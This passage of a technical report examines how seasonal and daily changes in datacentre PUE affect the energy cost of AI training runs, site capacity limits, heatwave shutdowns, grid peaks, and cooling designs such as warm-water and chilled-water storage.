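Frontier's supply water in 2023 was typically between 18 and 25 °C, well below the 32 °C limit. Its low overhead is therefore good evidence that a liquid-cooled site can do without chillers in a humid climate, but it does not show how a machine behaves on 45 °C water. The operators let the temperature drift with the weather, a strategy the leakage results favour. If Frontier's chips respond like the server in Zhang and colleagues' data, the rise from 18 to 25 °C adds about 2% to the power its computers draw in the warmest weeks, or 0.24 MW at average load. This hidden seasonal change would be a third as large as the whole cooling overhead.

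Swings in load are harder to manage than changes in the weather. Frontier's power can jump by more than 10 MW in seconds, while the cooling water has to travel through miles of pipe. As at Summit, the plant ramps down slowly when the load falls, which keeps the supply temperature steady but causes some overcooling.

Jadhav and Liu also looked for wasted energy in the cooling plant. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the overhead from the computing load, water temperatures and flow rates. Its PUE predictions were within 0.01 of the measured values 98.7% of the time. For each ten-minute interval, they counted any energy the plant used above the prediction as excess. The excess totalled 85 MWh for the year. It was highest in January and December, with a smaller peak in August, and lowest in May, June and September. They estimate that small changes to water temperature and flow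 could have recovered up to 82 MWh, or 13 MWh after strict checks.

Even the 85 MWh is only about 1.5% of the year's overhead, and it may not be waste. The model's average error was 0.019 MW on the readings it learned from and 0.026 MW on the rest, with as many errors above zero as below. Adding up only the errors above zero over 8,300 hours gives about 86 MWh, so a plant that wasted nothing would produce nearly the same total if the model were equally imprecise. The method also can't detect an inefficiency that lasted all year, because the model would learn it as normal. The 82 and 13 MWh figures come from the same model, and nobody has tried the changes on the real plant.

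The other long public record, from NLR's chiller-free centre in Colorado, also comes from a research site. Google's figures cover far larger campuses but don't include water temperatures, so outsiders can't use them to test a warm-water model.

### Nvidia's 45 °C specification

Nvidia's newest AI servers, a generation called Rubin, accept coolant at up to 45 °C. Business Today (2026) reported the company's announcement in June. TechRadar notes that IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60 °C liquid sixteen years earlier, but Nvidia is applying hot-water cooling to whole AI datacentres.

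According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, liquid cools every chip and networking component in Rubin, and the servers have no fans. This removes most of the heat that mixed racks release into the air, which is the main reason to run a chiller in summer. The coolant enters at 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. Ali Heydari, Nvidia's director of datacentre cooling, says a dry-cooled site in some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. The 57-city study makes this plausible, since 45 °C water passes the 99.5% mark on most of the world's land, though not in the hottest deserts.

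Nvidia says its processors run at full performance with 45 °C coolant, but it doesn't say how their power draw compares with that at lower temperatures. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Rubin's power stays constant as the coolant warms. If it rose as it did in the server they measured, going from 30 to 45 °C would add about 4% to server power. At the rate reported by Stahlhut and colleagues, it would add about 6%. On a 100 MW computing load, that is an extra 4 to 6 MW, more than the 3 MW saved by lowering PUE from 1.10 to 1.07. Better cold plates could make the newer chips less sensitive to coolant temperature, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a buyer should ask Nvidia to measure.

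Cooling with hot water can still be worthwhile when it uses slightly more energy, because the site needs less equipment. Becker and colleagues compared inlet water at 32 °C and 50 °C for a 1 MW datacentre in Chicago, Miami and Alexandria, Virginia. The hotter design needed no chillers or cooling towers in any of the cities and cut the cost of cooling and heat-recovery equipment by up to 75%.

Many sites will not get the full benefit at first. If Rubin servers share a water loop with older hardware that needs 32 °C water, the whole loop has to stay at 32 °C, and a dry-cooled site still has to run chillers on warm days.

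The 45 °C figure is a maximum, so a site can run cooler when the weather allows. In a mild month, a dry cooler could supply water at 25 or 30 °C by running its fans a little faster, and the chips would waste less power through leakage current. The operator would let the water reach 45 °C only on the hottest afternoons, when the fans also work hardest.

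## What does the variation add to the energy cost of a large training run?

To work out how much electricity a training run uses, a developer multiplies the power the computers draw in each hour by the site's PUE in that hour, then adds up the results:

run energy = sum over all hours of (IT power × PUE in that hour)

If the computers draw constant power, a training run's total energy use is its IT energy times the average PUE over the weeks it ran. This estimate is close even when power varies. For example, if a cluster draws 110 MW at a PUE of 1.10 and 90 MW at 1.30 for equal lengths of time, the estimate is off by less than 1%. Training power usually varies less than that from hour to hour, so the choice of weeks used for the average PUE matters more.

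### Why the days cancel and the seasons don't

A 90-day run includes 90 afternoons and 90 nights whatever hour it starts, so the developer can't avoid the added cost of hot afternoons by starting at midnight. The run can, however, fall entirely in summer or winter.

If PUE rises and falls as a smooth wave, the part of the swing that a run's starting date or hour can still affect is:

share of swing left = sin(πL/T) / (πL/T)

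The share is at most T/(πL) when the run's length, L, is much longer than the cycle's length, T, which is one day or one year.

| Length of run | Daily swing left, at most | Seasonal swing left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 90% | 100% |
| 1 week | 5% | 100% |
| 30 days | 1% | 99% |
| 90 days | 0.4% | 90% |
| 6 months | 0.2% | 64% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0% |

A 90-day run lasts about a quarter of a year, so it is as exposed to the seasons as a six-hour job is to the time of day. Real swings are less regular than smooth waves. Many sites have flat winters and a sharp summer peak, and a short run can fall entirely within that peak. The table is still a good guide to which swings do not average out over a run.

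A 90-day run with 100 MW of IT load would use more than 260 GWh at a site where PUE swings between 1.10 and 1.34 every day, as Lincoln Laboratory's may have done in June. Starting at the best hour instead of the worst would save at most 0.2 GWh.

### One run in different seasons

The same run uses 100 MW × 90 days × 24 hours, or 216 GWh, of IT energy. Each 0.01 of PUE therefore adds about 2.2 GWh. The table applies some of the measured PUEs to this run and prices the difference in energy at an assumed $80 per MWh. The cost is proportional to the tariff, so it would halve at $40.

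| Comparison | PUE | Site energy | Difference | Cost of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fleet, winter and summer quarters | 1.08 and 1.11 | 233 and 240 GWh | 6.5 GWh (2.8%) | $0.5 million |
| Storey County, autumn and summer quarters | 1.11 and 1.22 | 240 and 264 GWh | 24 GWh (9.9%) | $1.9 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory, January and July | 1.05 and 1.49 | 227 and 322 GWh | 95 GWh (42%) | $7.6 million |
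| Google's fleet and an average large site | 1.09 and 1.44 | 235 and 311 GWh | 76 GWh (32%) | $6.0 million |

The 1.44 in the last row is an Uptime Institute average, cited by Epoch AI, for datacentres of 30 MW or more. Moving a training run from such a site to one like Google's would save more than ten times as much energy as moving it from summer to winter within Google's fleet.

Lincoln Laboratory's row is an extreme case. It compares two single months, so the gap would probably be smaller for a 90-day run, and it scales up a research hall that was probably air-cooled. At a warm-water-cooled site like Frontier, PUE varied by only 0.07 across all seasons and loads, so the same run's energy use could vary by at most 15 GWh. Part of that variation in PUE came from changes in load.

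Because of rounding, the true difference in Google's row could be anywhere from 4 to 9 GWh. A run that spans two quarters, with 45 days at a PUE of 1.11 and 45 at 1.08, would use about 237 GWh.

### How published estimates treat PUE

Few AI developers publish hourly power and PUE, so outsiders have to estimate a run's energy. They typically multiply GPU-hours by the power of each GPU and by a single PUE, according to the review *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). Researchers get that PUE in very different ways.

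Google's accounting for its Gemini assistant comes closest to the hourly formula. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) add up energy over every machine and every hour and multiply by the campus's PUE, but they don't say what period that PUE covers. The study covers answering users' questions, not training, but the same method would work for a training run.

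They found that a median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025:

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory in the host machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Datacentre overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The IT energy is 0.22 Wh. The overhead would be 0.018 Wh at a PUE of 1.08 and 0.024 Wh at 1.11. Both round to 0.02, so rounding would hide Google's whole seasonal change in PUE. For water, Elsworth and colleagues chose to smooth out the seasons by multiplying energy use by the previous year's average water use per kWh.

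Reports on openly released models tend to use a fixed number:

- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers trained it in Texas. It uses a PUE of 1.2, which came from the datacentre's operator. The larger base model took about 1.5 GWh.
- *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss model family, multiplies 2 million GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts to get 1.1 GWh. The calculation has no PUE term. The supercomputing centre cools its machines with lake water, so its overhead may be low, but a PUE of 1.10 would still raise the total to about 1.2 GWh.
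- *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) deals with models trained on Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns. It uses 1.58, the Uptime Institute's industry average for 2023.

If Kaggle's computers were in Google datacentres with a PUE of 1.09, using the average PUE of 1.58 makes the energy estimate 45% too high, an error about as large as the gap between January and July at Lincoln Laboratory.

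*Made in Hungary* (2026), on Hungarian language models, avoids that mistake but makes a weak inference. It starts from a European average PUE of 1.6, then argues that the supercomputer Komondor's PUE must be much lower because Komondor ranks well on the Green500 list. That list ranks machines by how much computing they do per watt, which doesn't show how efficiently the building is cooled.

Epoch AI's cluster estimates also use one yearly average overhead for AI sites. This fits better than an industry-wide average, but the estimates still assume the same overhead all year for clusters in Nevada and Ohio.

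### How the PUE error compares with other errors

Using a single yearly PUE is a small source of error in most of these estimates, because the IT energy is much more uncertain.

Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, is a good case because its developers shared detailed training logs. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, estimate that the project took 3 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh, with a PUE of 1.25. When they changed their assumptions one at a time, a PUE of 1.10 lowered the energy estimate by 12% and a PUE of 1.40 raised it by 12%. Assuming that the GPUs were 50% busy instead of 95% lowered it by 27%. Nobody had recorded the GPUs' power draw, so the 95% came from the developers' observations.

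A yearly PUE suits Moshi fairly well because the project lasted nine months, and averaging over nine months of steady load leaves only about 30% of the seasonal swing in PUE. But Moshi's load was uneven, with about 13% of the runs using 89% of the computing. If the largest runs fell in the same summer, the yearly figure would be too low for them.

An energy estimate depends far more on which runs it counts than on how PUE varies. Training the final version of each part of Moshi took less than 4% of the project's computing. Most of the rest went on design and tuning, while debugging and failed runs together took almost 14%. An estimate that covered only the final runs would therefore miss nearly all of the project's energy use.

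The Olmo 3 figures show how much power can differ between stages of training. The report multiplies the GPUs' energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the IT equipment and by 1.2 for PUE. By this method, pretraining the larger model used about 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, and one stage of training on the smaller model used about 0.85. Both figures use the same multipliers, so the GPUs must have drawn about 37% less power in the second case.

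The 1.74 is also uncertain. With it, the pretraining figure works out to about 9.0 kW for every eight GPUs, but Newkirk and colleagues measured 7.7 kW for a whole eight-GPU node training GPT-3. Network switches and storage outside the nodes could explain some of the gap. If the rest is an error, it is several times larger than the 4% error from assuming a PUE of 1.20 if the site's PUE during the run was 1.25.

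| Assumption | Effect on the energy estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly PUE for a summer run, Google's fleet | 2% too low |
| Yearly PUE for a summer run, Storey County | 6% too low |
| PUE of 1.10 or 1.40 instead of 1.25, Moshi | 12% lower or higher |
| GPUs 50% busy instead of 95%, Moshi | 27% lower |
| Rated instead of measured node power, GPT-3 training | 33% too high |
| Industry-average PUE for a Google site | 45% too high |
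| Only the final runs, Moshi | Over 96% too low |

Companies that train the largest models publish much less than Kyutai, so their energy use is less certain. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of AI datacentres from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an error of 40% in IT power and 3% in PUE gives a combined error of 40.1%. Correcting the PUE for the season would therefore hardly improve the estimate.

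Even the amount of computing used in a training run is often a guess. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outside estimates of the computing used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

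An H100 GPU can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI. If training achieves a third of that, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 42 million GPU-hours, which is about 40 GWh of IT energy at 7.7 kW for eight GPUs. An outsider who guessed 2 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that used 10²⁶ would overestimate its IT energy by 40 GWh, while the seasonal change in PUE across Google's fleet would alter the run's total energy by 1.2 GWh.

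By the same conversion, the 216 GWh example run is more than five times as large as a 10²⁶ run, so it is bigger than most of Anthropic's 2026 runs. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, because its statement covers only most of its models, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The statement also applies only to Anthropic, which thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so outside estimates may be closer to the truth for other developers.

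If a developer meters its own servers and knows the IT energy to within 1%, the PUE becomes the largest remaining uncertainty. At Storey County, using the yearly PUE of 1.15 for a run between July and September 2025 would underestimate the total energy by 6%, or about 15 GWh for the example run.

### Does it pay to wait for cooler weather?

McDonald and colleagues recommend timing jobs to save energy. They suggest that moving a short job from day to night may save roughly 10%, and moving a weeks-long job from summer to winter may save 33%.

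The paper's own measurements support a seasonal saving slightly smaller than 33%. Going from the July PUE of 1.49 to 1.05 cuts the site's energy use by 0.44 / 1.49, or about 30%. A 33% saving would require a July PUE of about 1.57.

The 10% energy saving is about right for a job of an hour or so on a hot day. On 27 July 2020, running such a job in the best hour instead of the worst would have saved about 9%. A 12-hour job averages over more of the day, which shrinks a smooth daily swing to about 64% of its full size and reduces the saving to 6%. Outside the warm months, even a one-hour job would have saved very little.

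These percentages count only electricity, but waiting also leaves expensive chips unused. In Epoch AI's cost model, the capital cost of an AI datacentre is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, the computing equipment for a 100 MW run costs about $2.6 billion.

López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that such hardware lasts four years. If it loses value evenly over that time, it costs $650 million a year, $1.8 million a day or about $74,000 an hour, whether or not it is in use. Over 90 days that comes to $160 million, while electricity costs about $19 million at a PUE of 1.08.

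Each seasonal saving is therefore worth only a short period of idle time:

| PUE difference | Saving on the 90-day run | Idle time that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Google's fleet) | $0.5 million | 7 hours |
| 0.11 (Storey County) | $1.9 million | 26 hours |
| 0.44 (Lincoln Laboratory) | $7.6 million | 4.3 days |

Waiting from July to January would leave the equipment idle for about 180 days, which would cost $320 million and save at most $7.6 million. Electricity would have to cost about $3,400 per MWh, over 40 times the assumed tariff, for the savings to cover the cost of waiting. The actual loss would be a little larger, because idle servers still draw some power and the building costs money while unused. A developer would also release its model six months later.

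Pausing on hot afternoons would also waste more in equipment time than it saved in electricity. At Lincoln Laboratory on 27 July, PUE was 0.15 higher in the worst hour than in the best. Shifting an hour of a 100 MW run from the worst hour to the best would save 15 MWh, worth $1,200, but leave $74,000 worth of equipment time unused.

Whether waiting saves money depends on the value of the chips. Leaving old hardware idle costs little if the operator has already paid for it and nobody would rent it at a good price. With Lincoln Laboratory's seasonal gap, waiting six months breaks even if the equipment is worth about 2.4% of its new price. McDonald and colleagues wrote for researchers, many of whom share older machines with slack in the schedule, and their advice suits that setting far better than a company with new chips.

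### Slowing the chips down instead

McDonald and colleagues also tested a power cap, a setting that saves energy in any weather by limiting how much electricity each GPU can draw. They trained BERT, a small language model, on between 2 and more than 400 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which had a default limit of 250 watts.

| Cap | Change in training time | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 W | Almost none | Smaller saving than at 150 W |
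| 150 W | 6.8% longer | 13.7% less |
| 100 W | 31.4% longer | Not a practical option at this delay |

Chips use power less efficiently near their limit, so the last watts add little speed. The effect depends on the hardware. Running at reduced power saved more energy on the newer A100 GPUs than on the V100s, while the T4, a small low-power GPU, did best at its default setting.

For the example run, a 13.7% cut in the whole site's energy use would save 32 GWh, or $2.6 million. But the run would take six days longer, which would cost about $11 million in equipment time. The cap would save money overall only if electricity cost more than about $340 per MWh.

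Even that overstates the saving from a cap, because McDonald and colleagues measured only the energy of the GPUs, and the rest of each server keeps drawing power during the extra days. If GPUs account for 57% of the IT energy, as the 1.74 multiplier for Olmo 3 implies, and everything else draws constant power, the total falls by only about 5%, which saves 12 GWh, or $0.9 million. A cap makes more sense for a site short of power than for one short of chips.

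### Where timing and siting do pay

In a full datacentre, moving one job to winter moves another to summer. Suppose two 90-day runs each draw 100 MW before overhead at a site with Lincoln Laboratory's PUEs. The winter run uses 227 GWh and the summer run uses 322 GWh. The developer who gets the winter slot can report a footprint 30% lower than the other's, but the site uses 549 GWh in total whichever run goes first.

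Swapping jobs saves energy only if they draw different amounts of power. Pretraining usually draws more than lighter work such as fine-tuning. If one job draws 100 MW and the other 80 MW on the same chips, running the heavier one in winter saves 20 MW × 2,160 hours × 0.44, or 19 GWh. With the 0.03 gap across Google's fleet, the saving would be 1.3 GWh, worth about $100,000. That saving is small, but no chips have to wait, so an operator with both jobs ready to start might as well run the heavier one in winter.

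An operator that has to shut its servers down for a week each year can also save energy by choosing the hottest week. For 100 MW at Storey County, shutting down for a week in summer instead of autumn saves about 1.8 GWh, or $150,000. But work on the cooling plant is better done in cool weather, when the site has spare cooling capacity, as with Summit's February maintenance.

When a system has spare capacity, waiting for hours with lower overhead wastes little chip time. McDonald and colleagues ran most of their experiments while the laboratory's system was less busy, including during scheduled maintenance, and when it needed less cooling. All the experiments used only 782 kWh in total, so this saved at most a few hundred kilowatt-hours, but it used chips that would otherwise have sat idle. A university cluster that is busy in term time and quiet in the holidays has many idle hours.

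Choosing a better site has a larger and more lasting effect. A 100 MW computing load that runs all year at a PUE of 1.09 instead of 1.44 saves 307 GWh, worth about $25 million. AWS's Stockholm and Hyderabad regions differ by almost as much. The swapping problem applies here too, since moving a job into a full site in Sweden pushes another job out. The net saving comes from deciding where to put new chips, or how to cool the building that will hold them.

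Large AI developers have already made much of that saving. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the growth of cloud computing saved energy in the 2010s by moving work out of inefficient company server rooms, whereas the major AI laboratories start in efficient hyperscale buildings. Future gains would have to come mostly from better chips, models and scheduling. This holds for companies that train in their own best buildings, but a developer renting space at a colocation site with a PUE of 1.37 could still save a good deal.

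Over the equipment's assumed four-year life, the difference between a PUE of 1.44 and one of 1.09 is worth about $98 million, the same as leaving the equipment idle for 55 days. A developer that already has the chips would therefore lose less money by accepting the less efficient site if the better one would take more than about eight weeks longer to open.

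## How do the hottest hours limit the number of chips a site can run?

A few hot afternoons barely change the energy cost of a long training run, but they can determine how many chips the site is able to run. The grid connection, the substation or the on-site generators can deliver only so much power, and the computers share it with the cooling plant. Cooling takes the most in the worst hour of the year, so designers divide the limit by the ratio they expect in that hour:

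IT capacity = facility power limit / peak PUE

The table applies this to a site with a 1 GW limit. It converts IT power into chips using Epoch AI's overheads for Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times the power of the servers. A 1 kW GPU therefore needs about 1.74 kW of IT power.

| PUE | IT power | Overhead | 1 kW GPUs |
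|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 917 MW | 83 MW | 526,000 |
| 1.20 | 833 MW | 167 MW | 478,000 |
| 1.40 | 714 MW | 286 MW | 410,000 |

The 1.09 is Google's yearly average. A developer who planned with it would buy enough chips to draw 917 MW, and the site would need 1,100 MW on an afternoon with a PUE of 1.20. Near a PUE of 1.20, each extra 0.01 at the peak reduces the power available for computing by about 7 MW, or 4,000 of these GPUs.

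### Estimating capacity from satellite pictures

Companies seldom publish a peak PUE, so outsiders have to assume one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group does this for its directory of AI datacentres. Its researchers count the cooling units around a building, identify their type and measure their fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

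IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and used the model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document gives almost the same capacity. If the cooling overhead is 1.05, the building can run about 200 MW of computers, and at a peak PUE of 1.2 it needs 240 MW in total.

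Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. The 1.4 is roughly the average of the Uptime Institute's published figure of 1.44 for large datacentres and the research firm SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for a typical colocation site with Nvidia's AI servers. The 1.2 is based on the largest companies' lower averages, with an allowance added for hot days.

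The 1.2 default is 0.11 above Google's average, which leaves some margin for hot days, but the 1.4 default is slightly below Uptime's yearly average. A colocation site that averages 1.44 would probably peak higher. However, Epoch AI's peak is a ratio at full load, when PUE tends to be lower. The 1.2 looks low for at least one site, since Google's Storey County campus averaged 1.22 over a whole summer quarter.

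When an estimate starts from a site's cooling units, the assumed peak PUE affects only the total facility power. It changes the estimated number of chips when the estimate starts from total power, for example because a company has announced a "1 GW campus" without giving its IT power. In that case, raising the assumed peak PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 lowers the estimated number of chips by 14%.

The cooling model has larger errors of its own. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on operating conditions such as the weather. A dry cooler removes less heat in hotter air.

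In practice Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true capacity, and elsewhere fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But the researchers tuned the model on the reference data, so it may do somewhat worse on new sites. The estimates also depend on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't estimate their capacity.

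Power estimates are better when they combine several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The highest estimate was 37% above the lowest, about twice the percentage difference between a peak PUE of 1.2 and one of 1.4.

### Sizing for all but 88 hours

Newkirk and colleagues, in their study of power supplies for AI training sites, size each site with an explicit rule:

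design load = maximum IT load × 99th-percentile PUE × 1.05

The 99th-percentile PUE is the hourly PUE that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours, or about 88 a year. The 1.05 is a safety margin. The calculation uses Lei and Masanet's model for the hourly PUE and assumes nodes with eight H100 GPUs that draw 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most.

For 100,000 GPUs, the rule gives a design load of about 131 MW. The 12,500 nodes can draw up to 106 MW, so the PUE behind that figure must be about 1.17.

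| Part of the design load | Power |
|---|---|
| Average IT draw | 91 MW |
| Extra when every node is at its maximum | 15 MW |
| Overhead at a PUE of 1.17 | 19 MW |
| 5% margin | 6 MW |
| Total | 131 MW |

Including the margin, the site has 1.23 MW of supply for each MW of maximum IT load. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 for hyperscale sites and far below its figure of 1.4, partly because the study assumes efficient cooling at every location.

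The 88 hours above the design PUE should cause little trouble. If a heatwave pushed the PUE to 1.30, the 131 MW supply could still run 101 MW of computers, which is more than the 91 MW they draw on average. Demand would exceed the supply only briefly, when all the nodes peaked together, and batteries can cover those moments.

A developer could therefore fit more chips under the same limit by sizing for the average draw and using batteries to cover the peaks. With the same PUE and margin, 131 MW would support about 116,000 GPUs. That would leave only the 5% margin for a record heatwave, and the off-grid sites that Newkirk and colleagues also model have no utility to fall back on.

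### What happens when the cooling falls short

A site can also run out of cooling before it runs out of power. A recent example is Dawn, an AI supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. Scientific Computing World's *Heatwave forces temporary shutdown of Cambridge's Dawn AI supercomputer* cites a newspaper report that Dawn shut down after technical problems at its datacentre during the record heat of late June 2026. *Too hot to compute* (2026), a blog post by OpenWeather, which sells weather data, dates the shutdown to 27 June, the day after Norfolk reached 37.7 °C, a UK record for June. Users regained full access on 6 July.

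Nine days is about 2.5% of a year's computing. Researchers lost no data and did not have to repeat their paused jobs. Heat may not have been the only cause, because the datacentre was also expanding its power and cooling. University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption June 2025* lists several scheduled disruptions between June 2025 and the project's completion in 2026.

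Other universities kept their clusters running at reduced capacity. In Germany, the University of Siegen's *Throttling the HPC Cluster* (2026) announced that high temperatures had forced "significantly reduced resources" from 26 June. Users faced longer queues, but jobs that did not need particular nodes could still run. A year earlier, Stony Brook University (2025) in New York took part of its cluster offline in hot weather to keep the datacentre from overheating, and put most of the affected jobs back in the queue.

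Large companies have had the same trouble. During the UK's record heat of July 2022, two of Oracle's cooling units in London failed when they had to work beyond their design limits, according to ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* describes a more serious case on the same day, when several of Google's redundant cooling systems failed at once. Engineers couldn't repair them, so at 6 p.m. they powered down part of Google's London region to protect the machines, which took an estimated 35% of the region's virtual machines offline.

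The companies and universities that gave a cause blamed heat or cooling, not a shortage of electricity. Cases where a site reached its power limit would be harder to find, because an operator that slows its chips for an afternoon has little reason to announce it.

### The grid peaks on the same days

Hot weather raises a datacentre's power demand at the same time as air conditioners raise everyone else's. If the 1 GW site runs 833 MW of computers all year, it draws 875 MW on a winter day with a PUE of 1.05 and 1,000 MW at its summer peak of 1.20. The site therefore needs 125 MW more on an afternoon when the grid has little spare capacity.

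Extreme heat can leave grids with little spare power. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges*, reports record demand in the summer of 2026 on three American grids: Texas, the Great Plains, and PJM Interconnection, which serves the mid-Atlantic states and has many of the country's datacentres. Prices soared in PJM, and the Great Plains operator took emergency measures. Texas avoided both during a record heatwave in mid-July, which Storrow credits to its large stock of solar panels and batteries.

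Demand on PJM's grid peaked at around 6 p.m. on 2 July. By that hour solar output is falling, but the air is still hot and a datacentre's chillers are still running hard. E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* gave an early figure of 162 GW for the peak, just below the 165 GW record from 2006, and PJM thought demand would have passed the record if it had not paid large customers to cut back. Later preliminary data cited by ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, suggest that PJM did set a new record that day.

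That evening PJM warned large customers in three zones, including the one that covers northern Virginia, to be ready to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM never gave the order, though the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33A* states that conditions "nearly compelled" it to. On 14 July the department again authorised the use of backup generators as a last resort (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). A site can keep computing through such an order only if its generators can supply enough power. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI datacentres increasingly install backup capacity well below their peak load.

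New sites may face such cuts more often. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) describes a framework that PJM's board announced in January 2026. PJM would connect new large loads sooner, but could curtail those that bring no generation of their own when the grid is short of power. Hot weather could then lower a site's power limit while raising its PUE. If PJM cut the 1 GW site to 900 MW when its PUE was 1.20, the computers would have 750 MW instead of 833 MW.

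Lu and Xu simulate how a site might plan around such cuts, but they fix the PUE at about 1.10 and ignore its seasonal and daily changes. At that PUE, a 900 MW limit leaves 818 MW for computing, 9% more than at 1.20. Their planning method reduced curtailment from 9.1% to 2.8% and preserved 98.1% of the work on the largest training runs. Both results are probably a little optimistic for a site with chillers, because the curtailments would tend to come in its least efficient hours. Their fixed PUE is reasonable for a site with warm-water cooling, which is the kind they have in mind.

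*Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration* (Bera, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) models a datacentre whose overhead varies with the weather. Cooling and other overhead use 29% of its rated power in midwinter and 47% in midsummer, "when generation margins are tightest". The modelled temperature follows one smooth wave over the year and never passes 24 °C, so a July night is as hot as a July afternoon and there are no heatwaves. The overhead is also high for a new AI site. With the computers at their nominal 60% of rated power, it implies a PUE of about 1.5 in winter and 1.8 in summer.

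A grid planner would do better to calculate PUE hour by hour, from the same weather record used to forecast air-conditioning demand and solar output. Each simulated heatwave would then raise datacentre and air-conditioning demand at the same time, as a real one does.

### Ways to lower the peak

Warm-water cooling lowers peak PUE the most, but a backup chiller can undo much of the gain. For example, a site with a PUE of 1.07 might need chillers for the 88 hours a year when the air is too hot for its dry coolers to supply 45 °C water. If the chillers took over all the cooling in those hours, with a coefficient of performance of 4, the PUE would rise to 1.33. The yearly average would rise by less than 0.003, but a 1 GW site could run only 750 MW of computers instead of 935 MW.

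A better design keeps the dry coolers running and uses the chillers only for the heat that the dry coolers can't remove. If water returns from the racks at 55 °C and the air is at 42 °C, a dry cooler can cool the water to about 47 °C. The chillers then remove only the last 2 degrees, a fifth of the heat. The peak PUE is about 1.12, which leaves 891 MW for computing.

**Chilled-water storage** moves the chillers' work into the night. Suppose a 100 MW computing load needs 21 MW for its chillers on a hot afternoon, for a peak PUE of 1.29. To cover half of that cooling for four hours, the operator must store 210 MWh of cooling. If the water warms by 10 °C in use, the tank must hold about 18,000 cubic metres, or roughly seven Olympic pools. Peak power falls by about 10 MW, enough for nearly 9% more computers under the same limit. The chillers need spare capacity to refill the tank overnight, and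 they have the least on hot nights during a long heatwave. OpenWeather suggests cooling the building itself in advance, but chips heat a room so fast that this would help for minutes rather than hours.

**Extra evaporation** works quickly and needs almost no power. By the earlier estimates for a 35 °C afternoon, a cooling tower cuts the chiller's addition to PUE from 0.27 to 0.15 in dry air, which frees about 12 MW for every 100 MW of computing. At 80% humidity it frees only 3 MW. Water use is also a limit, because at about 2.65 litres per kWh, a 100 MW load would need up to 26 million litres over 100 hours.

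**Batteries** can supply the same 10 MW for four hours from about 42 MWh of storage. That is small by current standards, since the standard battery block in the study by Newkirk and colleagues stores 240 MWh. Larger cuts in peak load quickly become expensive. Training draws nearly constant power, so the battery has to discharge for many hours and has few hours of lower demand in which to recharge.

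In *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, Butt, Fatima and Li (2026) estimated how much on-site solar panels and batteries could reduce a site's grid connection. Spending $100 million cut the connection by about 6% when the load was nearly flat and by 13.3% when it varied more over the day. Spending $10 million cut it by 4.43%, so most of the benefit came from the first $10 million. Letting 5% of the load wait for up to an hour raised that cut to 4.84% and reduced the battery from 15.30 to 4.87 MWh.

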